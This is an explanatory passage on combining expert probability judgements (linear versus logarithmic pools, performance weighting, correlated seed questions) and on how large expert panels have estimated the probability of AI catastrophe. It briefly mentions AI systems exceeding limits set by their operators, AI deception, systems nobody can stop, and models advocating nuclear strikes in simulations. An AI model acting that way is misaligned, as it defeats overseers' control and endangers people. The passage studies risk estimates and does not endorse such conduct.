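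The same choice arises for whole distributions. A linear pool averages the experts' distributions. A logarithmic pool raises each distribution to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that the probabilities add to 1. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic pool is the same as averaging log-odds. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, combined the views of eight experts on the flow of steel through the US economy. They describe the linear pool as the more conservative choice because it keeps every value that any expert finds plausible, while the logarithmic pool excludes any value to which even one expert assigns zero probability.

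Colson and Cooke use the numbers 0.01 and 0.99 to illustrate how much ordinary and geometric averaging can differ. The ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.0995. If these were two experts' probabilities for one event, the geometric mean of their probabilities that it won't happen would also be 0.0995. The two geometric means have to be rescaled to sum to 1, a step that is easy to miss, and each then becomes 50%, the same as the ordinary average.

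Two mathematical properties favour the logarithmic pool, which averages the experts' log-odds. One is that it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the answers are combined. Suppose the five experts learn something that is ten times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't. Updating their ordinary average of 9.4% on this evidence gives 51%, but if each expert updates first, the average of their new answers is only 37%. The logarithmic pool gives 18% in either order.

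The other property concerns independent events. Suppose one expert gives each of two safeguards a 10% chance of failing, another gives each 90%, and both consider the failures independent. Their probabilities that both safeguards fail are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Averaging their answers for each safeguard first gives 50% for each, and multiplying these gives 25%. The logarithmic pool gives 25% either way if the analyst pools the probabilities of all four outcomes (both safeguards fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, neither fails). Averaging only the log-odds that both fail gives 17%. So a risk model that pools the experts' answers at each step can give a different total from one that pools only their totals, whether it averages probabilities or log-odds.

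Neither property determines how to treat an expert who answers 0.01%. If she has noticed that some necessary step is impossible, the others should move their estimates most of the way towards hers. If she is overconfident, the logarithmic pool pulls the panel's combined estimate down too far. An insurer who thinks each of the five experts is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, because there is then a one-in-five chance that the risk is 30%. For very small probabilities, the choice of rule can matter more than the choice of experts, so a panel's report should state which rule it used.

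Many analysts combine ranges by averaging their limits, as in the usual IDEA calculation. Cooke and colleagues call this "a very common and rather severe mistake" when the aim is to combine distributions. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either and contains no value that either expert considers likely. A linear pool would spread the probability over the two original ranges. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the averaged limits failed a calibration test at the 5% level.

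Averaging the limits of experts' ranges does the most harm when the ranges are far apart. The reef groups' ranges came from the same kind of averaging but were still fairly well calibrated, probably because discussion had cleared up some of the misunderstandings that cause such differences.

An organiser who wants only a single best guess may still do better by pooling the experts' whole distributions than by averaging their medians. In one elicitation for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of the pooled distributions were close to 200. Across 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median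 of an equal-weight pool, and 1.65 times as large as taking the median of a performance-weighted pool. They describe the second figure as a 65% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.65 corresponds to a reduction of 39%.

Adding more experts to a panel doesn't necessarily make their average forecast more reliable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, reports that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts appear to have a very fat tail, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare. His simulations show that averages of such forecasts may never stabilize as the sample grows. This is a problem for quantities with no upper limit, such as damage in dollars. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so a single absurd answer has only a limited effect on their average.

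### The dispute over performance weights

Much of the evidence for performance weights comes from their inventor and his co-authors. Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 professionally commissioned studies from 2006 to 2015. They scored each pool on the seed questions by multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weights scored higher in all but one study, and their score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weights.

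Robert Clemen had already objected that comparisons like this use the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which gives the method an advantage. A fair test would use the questions the panels were convened to answer, but the true answers to those seldom become known.

Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the pooled answer on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights when they extended the test to 28 studies, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended it to 40.

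Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights, and he illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and the other gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts score equally on all ten tosses, so the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst leaves out a tail to use as the test question, the first expert outweighs the second by four to one on the other nine tosses, and the pool gives tails only 32%. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the pool's probability for heads to 32%, so the pool looks worse on every toss.

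The bias is real, but the example uses two exactly tied experts, the case where one missing answer matters most. If one expert is far ahead, leaving out a question usually changes the weights very little. The example doesn't show how much of Lin and Cheng's null result comes from this bias.

Later studies held back several questions at a time. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later reported that they did better in 42 of 49 studies. The typical advantage was a factor of 1.63, roughly half the in-sample figure.

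Almost all of this advantage comes from the narrower ranges that performance weights produce. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the held-back questions, with an average calibration score of 0.54, compared with 0.43 for performance weights. (A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, but with two or three test questions even a poor source can score well.) In the earlier set of 33 studies, the information score for performance weights was about double that for equal weights, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range.

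Whether this is an improvement depends on what the ranges are for. Because the two scores are multiplied, doubling the information score fully makes up for halving the calibration score. That may suit someone who estimates the average burden of food poisoning. A range that is too narrow is a bigger problem for a regulator who worries about the worst plausible outcome from an AI system, so the regulator might reasonably prefer the equal-weight pool.

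The weights can also depend heavily on which seed questions are used. One of the 49 studies, on ice sheets, had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which allowed 560 different training sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three questions the analyst left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

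They then tested more directly whether experts differ at all. If scores differ only by chance, such as through tiredness or an unlucky question, then shuffling the answers to each question among the panel members should produce similar scores. They shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. By chance alone, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some people are better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least within a single session on a single set of topics.

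Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off may weaken performance weighting. He gave eight artificial experts 20 seed questions and tested the pools on 40 new quantities. Without a cut-off, performance weights had a prediction score 14% to 19% better than equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, their score ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than equal weights, because most of the weight went to one or two experts. Colson and Cooke had found that optimising the cut-off improved the pool considerably, but they measured the improvement on the same questions used to set the cut-off.

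### Seed questions that share a cause

The chi-square calculation assumes that seed questions are independent, and Calleo's main point is that they often aren't. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. If violence rose everywhere that year for a reason nobody foresaw, most of the true values would fall above every expert's ranges, and the calculation would treat one understandable mistake as many as eight separate ones.

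Calleo's correction estimates how many independent questions the seed questions are equivalent to. The simplest version uses that smaller number in place of N. If Anna's and Ben's ten questions were equivalent to only five, 2NI would halve for both. Anna's calibration score would rise from 0.68 to 0.86 and Ben's from 0.002 to 0.057. Ben's share of the weight would grow from 0.7% to 14%, and he would pass a cut-off of 0.05. The software that many analysts use already has a setting for this calculation, but nobody had offered a statistical basis for choosing its value.

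In simulations with 100 strongly related questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. With ten questions, the more usual number, it rejected at most 14%. Each additional related question helps less, and when every pair has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

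Calleo also analysed real data from three studies, each with 18 to 21 related seed questions. By his main estimates, each set carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent questions. The panel on political violence still scored poorly after he corrected for this. All 15 experts he scored had calibration scores below 0.001 before the correction, and only one came close to 0.05 after it. That expert's corrected score ranged from 0.01 to 0.10, depending on how Calleo modelled the links between the questions.

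The correction also left the simulated pools about as accurate as before or slightly worse, because the standard score's excessive penalties mostly fell on experts who deserved them. The correction is more useful as a warning about what a low calibration score means, and it also casts some doubt on the cross-validation results. When an analyst splits related questions at random, the same surprise affects both halves, so an expert who happened to foresee it will do well in both. Calleo recommends keeping related questions in the same half, but the tests that produced the 26 wins in 33 studies and 42 in 49 didn't do this.

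### Seed questions for an AI catastrophe

Seed questions close to the panel's subject were fairly easy to find for the steel study, because a government agency publishes figures on the industry. Dong and colleagues suggest, for example, asking what fraction of US pig iron Indiana consumed in a given period. Williams and colleagues summarise advice to prefer questions from the experts' own field over those from a neighbouring one, and questions about the future over questions about the past.

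The hospital question from earlier sections could have tolerable seed questions, since police forces, insurers and hospitals hold unpublished figures about attacks and defences. A catastrophe caused by AI, such as one that kills millions of people, has no such close relatives. The best an organiser can do is to ask about parts of the problem or about distant comparisons, as in these invented examples:

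| Seed question | What it tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 40 security exercises will an AI system due out next month solve? | Knowledge of AI progress | Whether success in tests leads to harm |
| In how many of 100 unpublished test runs did an AI system exceed the limits set by its operators? | Knowledge of how current systems behave | More capable systems that nobody can stop |
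| What share of hospitals restored their records from backups in last year's drill? | Knowledge of defences | Attacks that no drill has rehearsed |
| How many industrial accidents killed more than 100 people between 1990 and 2020? | A sense of how often rare disasters happen | Everything specific to AI |

Calleo's argument implies a further problem for questions about AI progress, because most of them depend on how fast AI systems improve in general. If progress over the next six months is faster than the panel expected, nearly all the true values will land above nearly everyone's ranges, and ten questions may be worth only two or three independent ones. The scores will then mostly reflect who was right about the overall pace of progress. Even with Calleo's correction, nobody can tell from a single period whether the panel had bad luck or a shared bias. Organisers could reduce the problem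 by mixing in questions on subjects such as law enforcement, hospital management and industrial safety.

Scores on independent questions would still have to predict skill at a very different task. They may do so, because calibration seems to be partly a habit. Someone who gives wide ranges when she is unsure about hospital backups may do the same when she is unsure about a catastrophe. The shuffling test shows that differences in calibration between people aren't just noise.

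The evidence that skill carries over to remote subjects is much weaker. In a 1988 experiment, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance on factual questions from their own field. The cross-validation studies show only that skill on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions in the same study. Cooke and colleagues warn that the results might not extend to the questions of interest if the differences between experts come from something particular to the seed questions.

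Calibration is harder to check for very small probabilities. Seed questions in the classical model test whether the truth falls outside an expert's 90% range about one time in ten, but not whether an expert's 1% should have been 0.1%. To check that with yes-or-no forecasts, an organiser would need about 300 independent events to which the expert had given 1%. If the 1% were right, the chance that none of them occurred would be about 5%, and with fewer events it would be higher. No panel on AI risk could ask that many suitable questions.

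Seed questions also have to be worth the effort of preparing them. Hanea and Nane call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Cooke and colleagues say that agreeing on good seed questions often takes longer than writing them, but they consider the shortage of qualified analysts an even bigger obstacle.

That effort is probably justified for the hospital question, because the seed questions can come from the same field and the panel's answer may decide which safeguards a regulator requires. The evidence supports a more limited use of seed questions for a catastrophe. An organiser could ask ten to twenty varied seed questions, exclude only experts who fail as badly as Ben, and weight everyone else equally. Publishing the result with and without the excluded experts would show readers how much it depends on the assumption that skill carries over.

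## Large expert panels on AI risk

Since 2022, researchers have asked several large panels for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, although almost no good seed questions exist for that subject. The published answers range from below 0.1% to above 20%, partly because the panels disagree and partly because they answered different questions about harms of very different sizes.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

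Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. The three Delphi rounds took place in September, October and November 2025.

To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team could track responses to 826 of its invitations, and 163 of those people (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, where the response rate is unknown. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

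The list of risks comes from a repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and ranges from leaks of private data to AI-designed weapons. For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to September 2030. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

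Each expert did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies keep their present practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the mean chance of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
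|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5% in either scenario.

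### Can the 24 numbers be read together?

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe by 2030, and they warn against inferring it from the 18 risks at 10% or more, because the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

The categories also overlap. The team acknowledges that an AI system that helps someone make a weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competitive dynamics is more a cause of other disasters than a disaster itself. One event could therefore count towards several of the 24 figures. If the overlap were complete, the chance of any catastrophe would be 21.5%, the largest single figure. Even that lower limit assumes that the same people answered every question, but those who rated dangerous capabilities had all claimed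 expertise in it and may be more worried about AI than the rest of the panel.

The definition of catastrophe mixes very different outcomes. The team set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. If a rater added up the damage over several years, a risk that costs the world $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion by 2030 without getting any worse. Another rater might have been thinking of a million deaths, and the published percentage does not separate the two.

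The published figures are also means, which a few very high answers can pull up. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe, so the means for some risks may well have been pulled up this way. The 10% line has no special status. The interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different panel might have put that risk on the other side of the line.

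The severity ranking is somewhat more reliable than the severity levels, since a habit of answering too high would raise all 24 figures. It still isn't very reliable, because a different group rated each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity, but eighth when the whole panel picked three top concerns from the full list.

The difference between the scenarios is probably the most reliable result, because the same experts answered both versions. The drop of about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities is large even if both figures are too high. But the team described the mitigations in a single sentence, so one expert may have pictured voluntary testing and another an international treaty.

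The analysts used no seed questions, so they could not detect a badly calibrated expert or panel. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The study's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less careful and says that 18 of the risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The team notes that its results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but estimates of 2% and 15% would also meet that standard.

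### Four other sources of estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century was roughly 3%, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

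The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions roughly every month for three years. It began with 339 experts. In one early round, LEAP (2025) collected answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The ninth round ran in May and June 2026 and covered catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts for two levels of harm. The larger was an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030,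 the chances are 1%, 5% and 10%. The smaller harm was a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median forecast for this was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

In a narrower study of AI-enabled biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters how certain AI capabilities would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. Respondents estimated that these capabilities would multiply the risk by two to five.

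AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed authors of papers at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Results from the 2024 survey appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. The mean was 18.3%.

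| Source | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, 2025 | Catastrophic outcome from one named risk by September 2030, business as usual | Mean up to 21.5% |
| LEAP, 2026 | Event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Expert median 62% |
| LEAP, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dead because of AI by 2030 | Expert median 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% (AI experts), 0.4% (superforecasters) |
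| AI Impacts, 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

Most of the estimates in these rows can't contradict one another, because they concern different outcomes. The Delphi study and LEAP's smaller harm event are similar enough for a rough comparison. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16% for any AI-driven event, with a threshold of only 50 deaths. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure, 21.5%, for just one of 24 risks, over a slightly shorter period, with a threshold of a million deaths and the same financial loss as LEAP's.

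Differences in method explain some of the gap. The Delphi figures are means, and they include intangible harms and perhaps losses that build up over years, while LEAP asked about a single event. The two panels probably also disagree about the risk itself. For the chance of any large AI disaster by about 2030, the LEAP answer is more useful because it covers all causes together and people will be able to check it.

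### Wording

AI Impacts has the best evidence on how question wording affects answers because it randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions. Without random assignment, a difference in answers could come from differences between the people who received each version.

Survey respondents gave very different dates for when AI can do all human work, depending on which of two similar-sounding questions they answered. In the 2024 survey, the median date was 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for every occupation being fully automatable. The gap was even larger in 2023, at 69 years. A reader who sees only the task date will think that researchers expect a transformation within a working lifetime, a conclusion the occupation date does not support.

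The questions about extinction are less sensitive to wording. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for two of the three versions and 10% for the third. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. But the version with the higher median asked only about extinction through humans' inability to control advanced AI, which can't be more probable than AI causing extinction in any way. Mentioning loss of control may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

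A summary can also misstate the question that experts answered. An early LEAP round described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute published the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the mistake. An expert could answer 23% for "rapid" because they expect that share of the panel to choose it, while being certain that most of the panel will choose "moderate". The institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

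### Scale

Experts' probability estimates depend heavily on the size of the harm. The ninth LEAP round is good evidence of this because it asked the same panel about a smaller and a much larger harm. For 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and between 1% and 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity. A headline that gives the probability of "AI catastrophe" without the threshold can therefore be wrong by a factor of 12 or more.

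The answer format also affects the estimates. Experiments by Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed that people who spread probability over a list of categories lean towards giving each an equal share. The Delphi study's experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, so equal shares would put 20% on catastrophe. This may partly explain why no risk came out below 5%, even with mitigations. A panel that saw seven levels of harm, only one of them catastrophic, might have given lower figures. Nobody has tried this with AI risks, so the size of the effect in this study is unknown.

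Free-form answers may overstate small probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses the possibility that people with little practice at probabilities write "5%" when they mean something far smaller. On most forms, 5% and 1% are the obvious small numbers, and an expert who thinks the chance is one in a million has to deliberately write 0.0001%.

The choice between a mean and a median matters most when answers are this uneven. In the 2023 survey, the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* mistakenly called the 5% a mean.

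### Who accepts the invitation

People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend time on a survey about it. An extreme case is the audience at a public Harvard University event on AI and existential risk, who answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 40% to 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Self-selection probably explains much of this gap, but it can't be the only cause, because the audience also had different backgrounds, answered in ranges, saw slightly different wording and was surveyed more than two years later.

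AI Impacts tries to limit self-selection. It writes to every author it can reach instead of asking for volunteers, pays respondents, and says in the invitation only that the survey is about the future of AI progress. It has also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, which made little difference to the response rate. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

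Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is the most convincing evidence that the 5% did not come from a committed minority.

That check was for the 2023 survey, when 15% of those invited responded. In 2024, 10% responded and the median doubled. About half of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions gave at least a 10% chance, and that half is less than 4% of everyone invited. The researchers who didn't answer may hold the same views, but the survey's answers can't show that. The organisers also suspect that they heard from too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the addresses came from.

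The Delphi study is more exposed to this problem than the AI Impacts surveys are, because it invited people who work on AI risk, accepted volunteers, and let each expert choose which risks to rate. This is a reasonable way to find people who understand 24 specialised subjects, but every stage also selects for people who consider those subjects important.

### Specialists or trained forecasters

The tournament asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions, and the specialists' median estimate for extinction from AI was about eight times as high. The difference could come from selection rather than knowledge of AI, because people who fear an AI catastrophe are more likely to make a career of studying it. Organisers can't separate the two explanations by assigning people at random to become specialists.

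More recent LEAP results show a much smaller difference between experts and superforecasters, though on milder questions. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also tracks how the same people's views changed over nine months. They rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose nearly twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, and ended close to the experts'.

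Differences within a group are often larger than differences between groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts were asked how likely AI is to solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, and a published median alone shows neither the disagreement nor the uncertainty.

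### Which forecasts have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Across all subjects, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists three standard tests on which AI systems scored much higher than the participants had expected. The experts had assigned the actual results probabilities of 21.4% on a mathematics test, 25% on a general knowledge test and 43.5% on a test of reading long texts. The superforecasters had assigned them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

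None of those probabilities is absurd on its own. If the three tests were independent, the combined results would have been about 17 times as probable given the experts' figures as given the superforecasters'. But all three tests depend on the same general trend, as seed questions about AI progress do. Treated as one surprise, the results favour the experts by a factor of about two to four.

Participants in the biological-risk study made a more striking error. They expected AI to reach one of the capability thresholds only after 2030, but AI systems had already crossed it in early 2025. This mistake about existing systems is worrying because the panel's job was to estimate the consequences of that capability.

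More recent forecasts have been mixed in accuracy. The table compares median forecasts with the scores or task lengths that AI systems reached. The first two rows are LEAP experts' forecasts for 2026, and the others are forecasts for 2025 from a separate survey.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 14% | At least 33%, well before the end of 2026 |
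| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The programming forecast, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, was too low by a factor of more than two. The forecast of task length has not resolved yet, but the record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. More than four fifths of the rise that the experts expected by December had happened within three weeks. (The survey closed on 11 May, so a few of them may have answered after seeing the news.)

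Forecasts in the 2025 survey were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* judges the median forecasts to be mostly good, except on Cybench. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says of the same survey that people were about right on test scores, underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Forecasters therefore don't underestimate everything about AI, though they underestimated technical progress in most of the resolved cases and were close in some.

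### What the misses imply for catastrophe

LEAP's conditional forecasts imply that forecasters who underestimate AI progress should raise their estimates of catastrophe. The median expert gives a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity in a five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A forecaster who adopted these figures would raise her estimate fivefold if she went from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress. If she instead moved to even odds between the two, her estimate would rise to about 6%. The proportional change for 2030 is larger, from 0.08% to 1%, although the institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as roughly a fivefold increase.

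That reasoning assumes a link between capability and harm that none of the resolved questions tests. An expert can predict every test score correctly and still be wrong about the harm, for instance if a first disaster leads governments to act in time. Some LEAP respondents expected such warning events to prevent a larger catastrophe. Experts could even underestimate how fast AI progresses while overestimating how often it causes harm.

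If a single risk did not occur within a few years, that would reveal little about its probability, because the outcome is almost as likely under an estimate of 10% as under one of 1%. If none of the Delphi study's 18 risks occurred, that would be more informative about the group. The probability of this would be 15% if the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, but could be nearly 80% if they overlapped completely.

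Panels can learn more from questions about smaller harms and about how institutions respond, if the organisers define the questions well. LEAP's experts gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the models were already public, although it was plainly the kind of intervention the question was about.

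Cybercrime losses offer a clearer test of whether the LEAP panel, which underestimated what AI systems can do, has also underestimated the damage, and the 2026 total will be one of the first results. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. The median LEAP expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. One year's total won't show how much of the loss AI caused, and it isn't direct evidence about the risk of millions of deaths.

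## Whether one precise probability claims too much

Nobody can tell from a figure like 10% whether the expert behind it has watched a thousand similar cases or none. Some researchers therefore object to single probabilities for AI catastrophes, such as those the large panels gave. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A precise probability should reflect evidence, and a more precise one should reflect more evidence.
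2. The evidence about unprecedented AI harms is thin and mostly indirect.
3. So a single precise number for such a harm gives readers a false idea of how much the experts know.

The second premise is hard to dispute. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn cites a study in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. That figure doesn't show how a real crisis would unfold or how far leaders would follow a model's advice. Touzet and colleagues also attribute most of the uncertainty about AI to gaps in knowledge, which exist partly because outside researchers often can't examine the models.

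The first premise is more doubtful. If a probability is a degree of belief, even someone who knows very little can have one, and she claims too much only if she presents it as a measurement. The conclusion also depends on what else readers see. Readers are not misled if they see "10%, from eight experts whose estimates ranged from 0.1% to 60% and who had no direct data", but a newspaper may print only the 10%.

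Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) draw the stronger conclusion stated in their title, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and call the practice of giving such probabilities "pseudo-quantification". Lohn would keep asking experts for probabilities but wants them to describe their ignorance separately.

### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish chance variation at a known rate (aleatoric uncertainty) from ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which includes not knowing the rate. Two experts can give the same probability with very different mixtures of these uncertainties.

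Suppose Carla and David both give a certain kind of attack on a hospital a 10% chance of success. Carla has records of 1,000 comparable attacks, of which 100 succeeded. David has no records. He thinks there is an 80% chance that hospitals have fixed the weakness the attack relies on. He estimates that the attack works 1% of the time if they have fixed it and 46% of the time if they haven't. His overall probability is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46% = 10%.

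Then one new attack succeeds. Carla now has 101 successes in 1,001 attacks, so her estimate rises only to 10.1%. David's should rise to 42%. A success is 46 times as probable if the weakness remains as it is if the weakness is gone, so his probability that it remains rises from 20% to 92%, and his new estimate is 0.92 × 46% + 0.08 × 1% = 42.4%. If the attack had failed, his estimate would have fallen to 6.4%, while Carla's would have stayed just under 10%.

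Carla and David should also make different predictions about a series of attacks. Both expect an average of two successes in 20 attacks, but Carla puts the chance of five or more at 4%. David puts it at 20%, because the same weakness would leave every hospital exposed.

David still expressed everything in ordinary probabilities, but he needed a distribution over possible rates. The example therefore counts against using single numbers, not against using probability. Bates takes a similar approach in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay-contest entry. He gives 1.6% as his best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

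Lohn objects that a distribution imposes a structure that analysts can rarely justify. David might struggle to explain why he put the chance that hospitals have fixed the weakness at 80%. If he had chosen 60%, his overall probability would have been 19%.

### A range of probabilities

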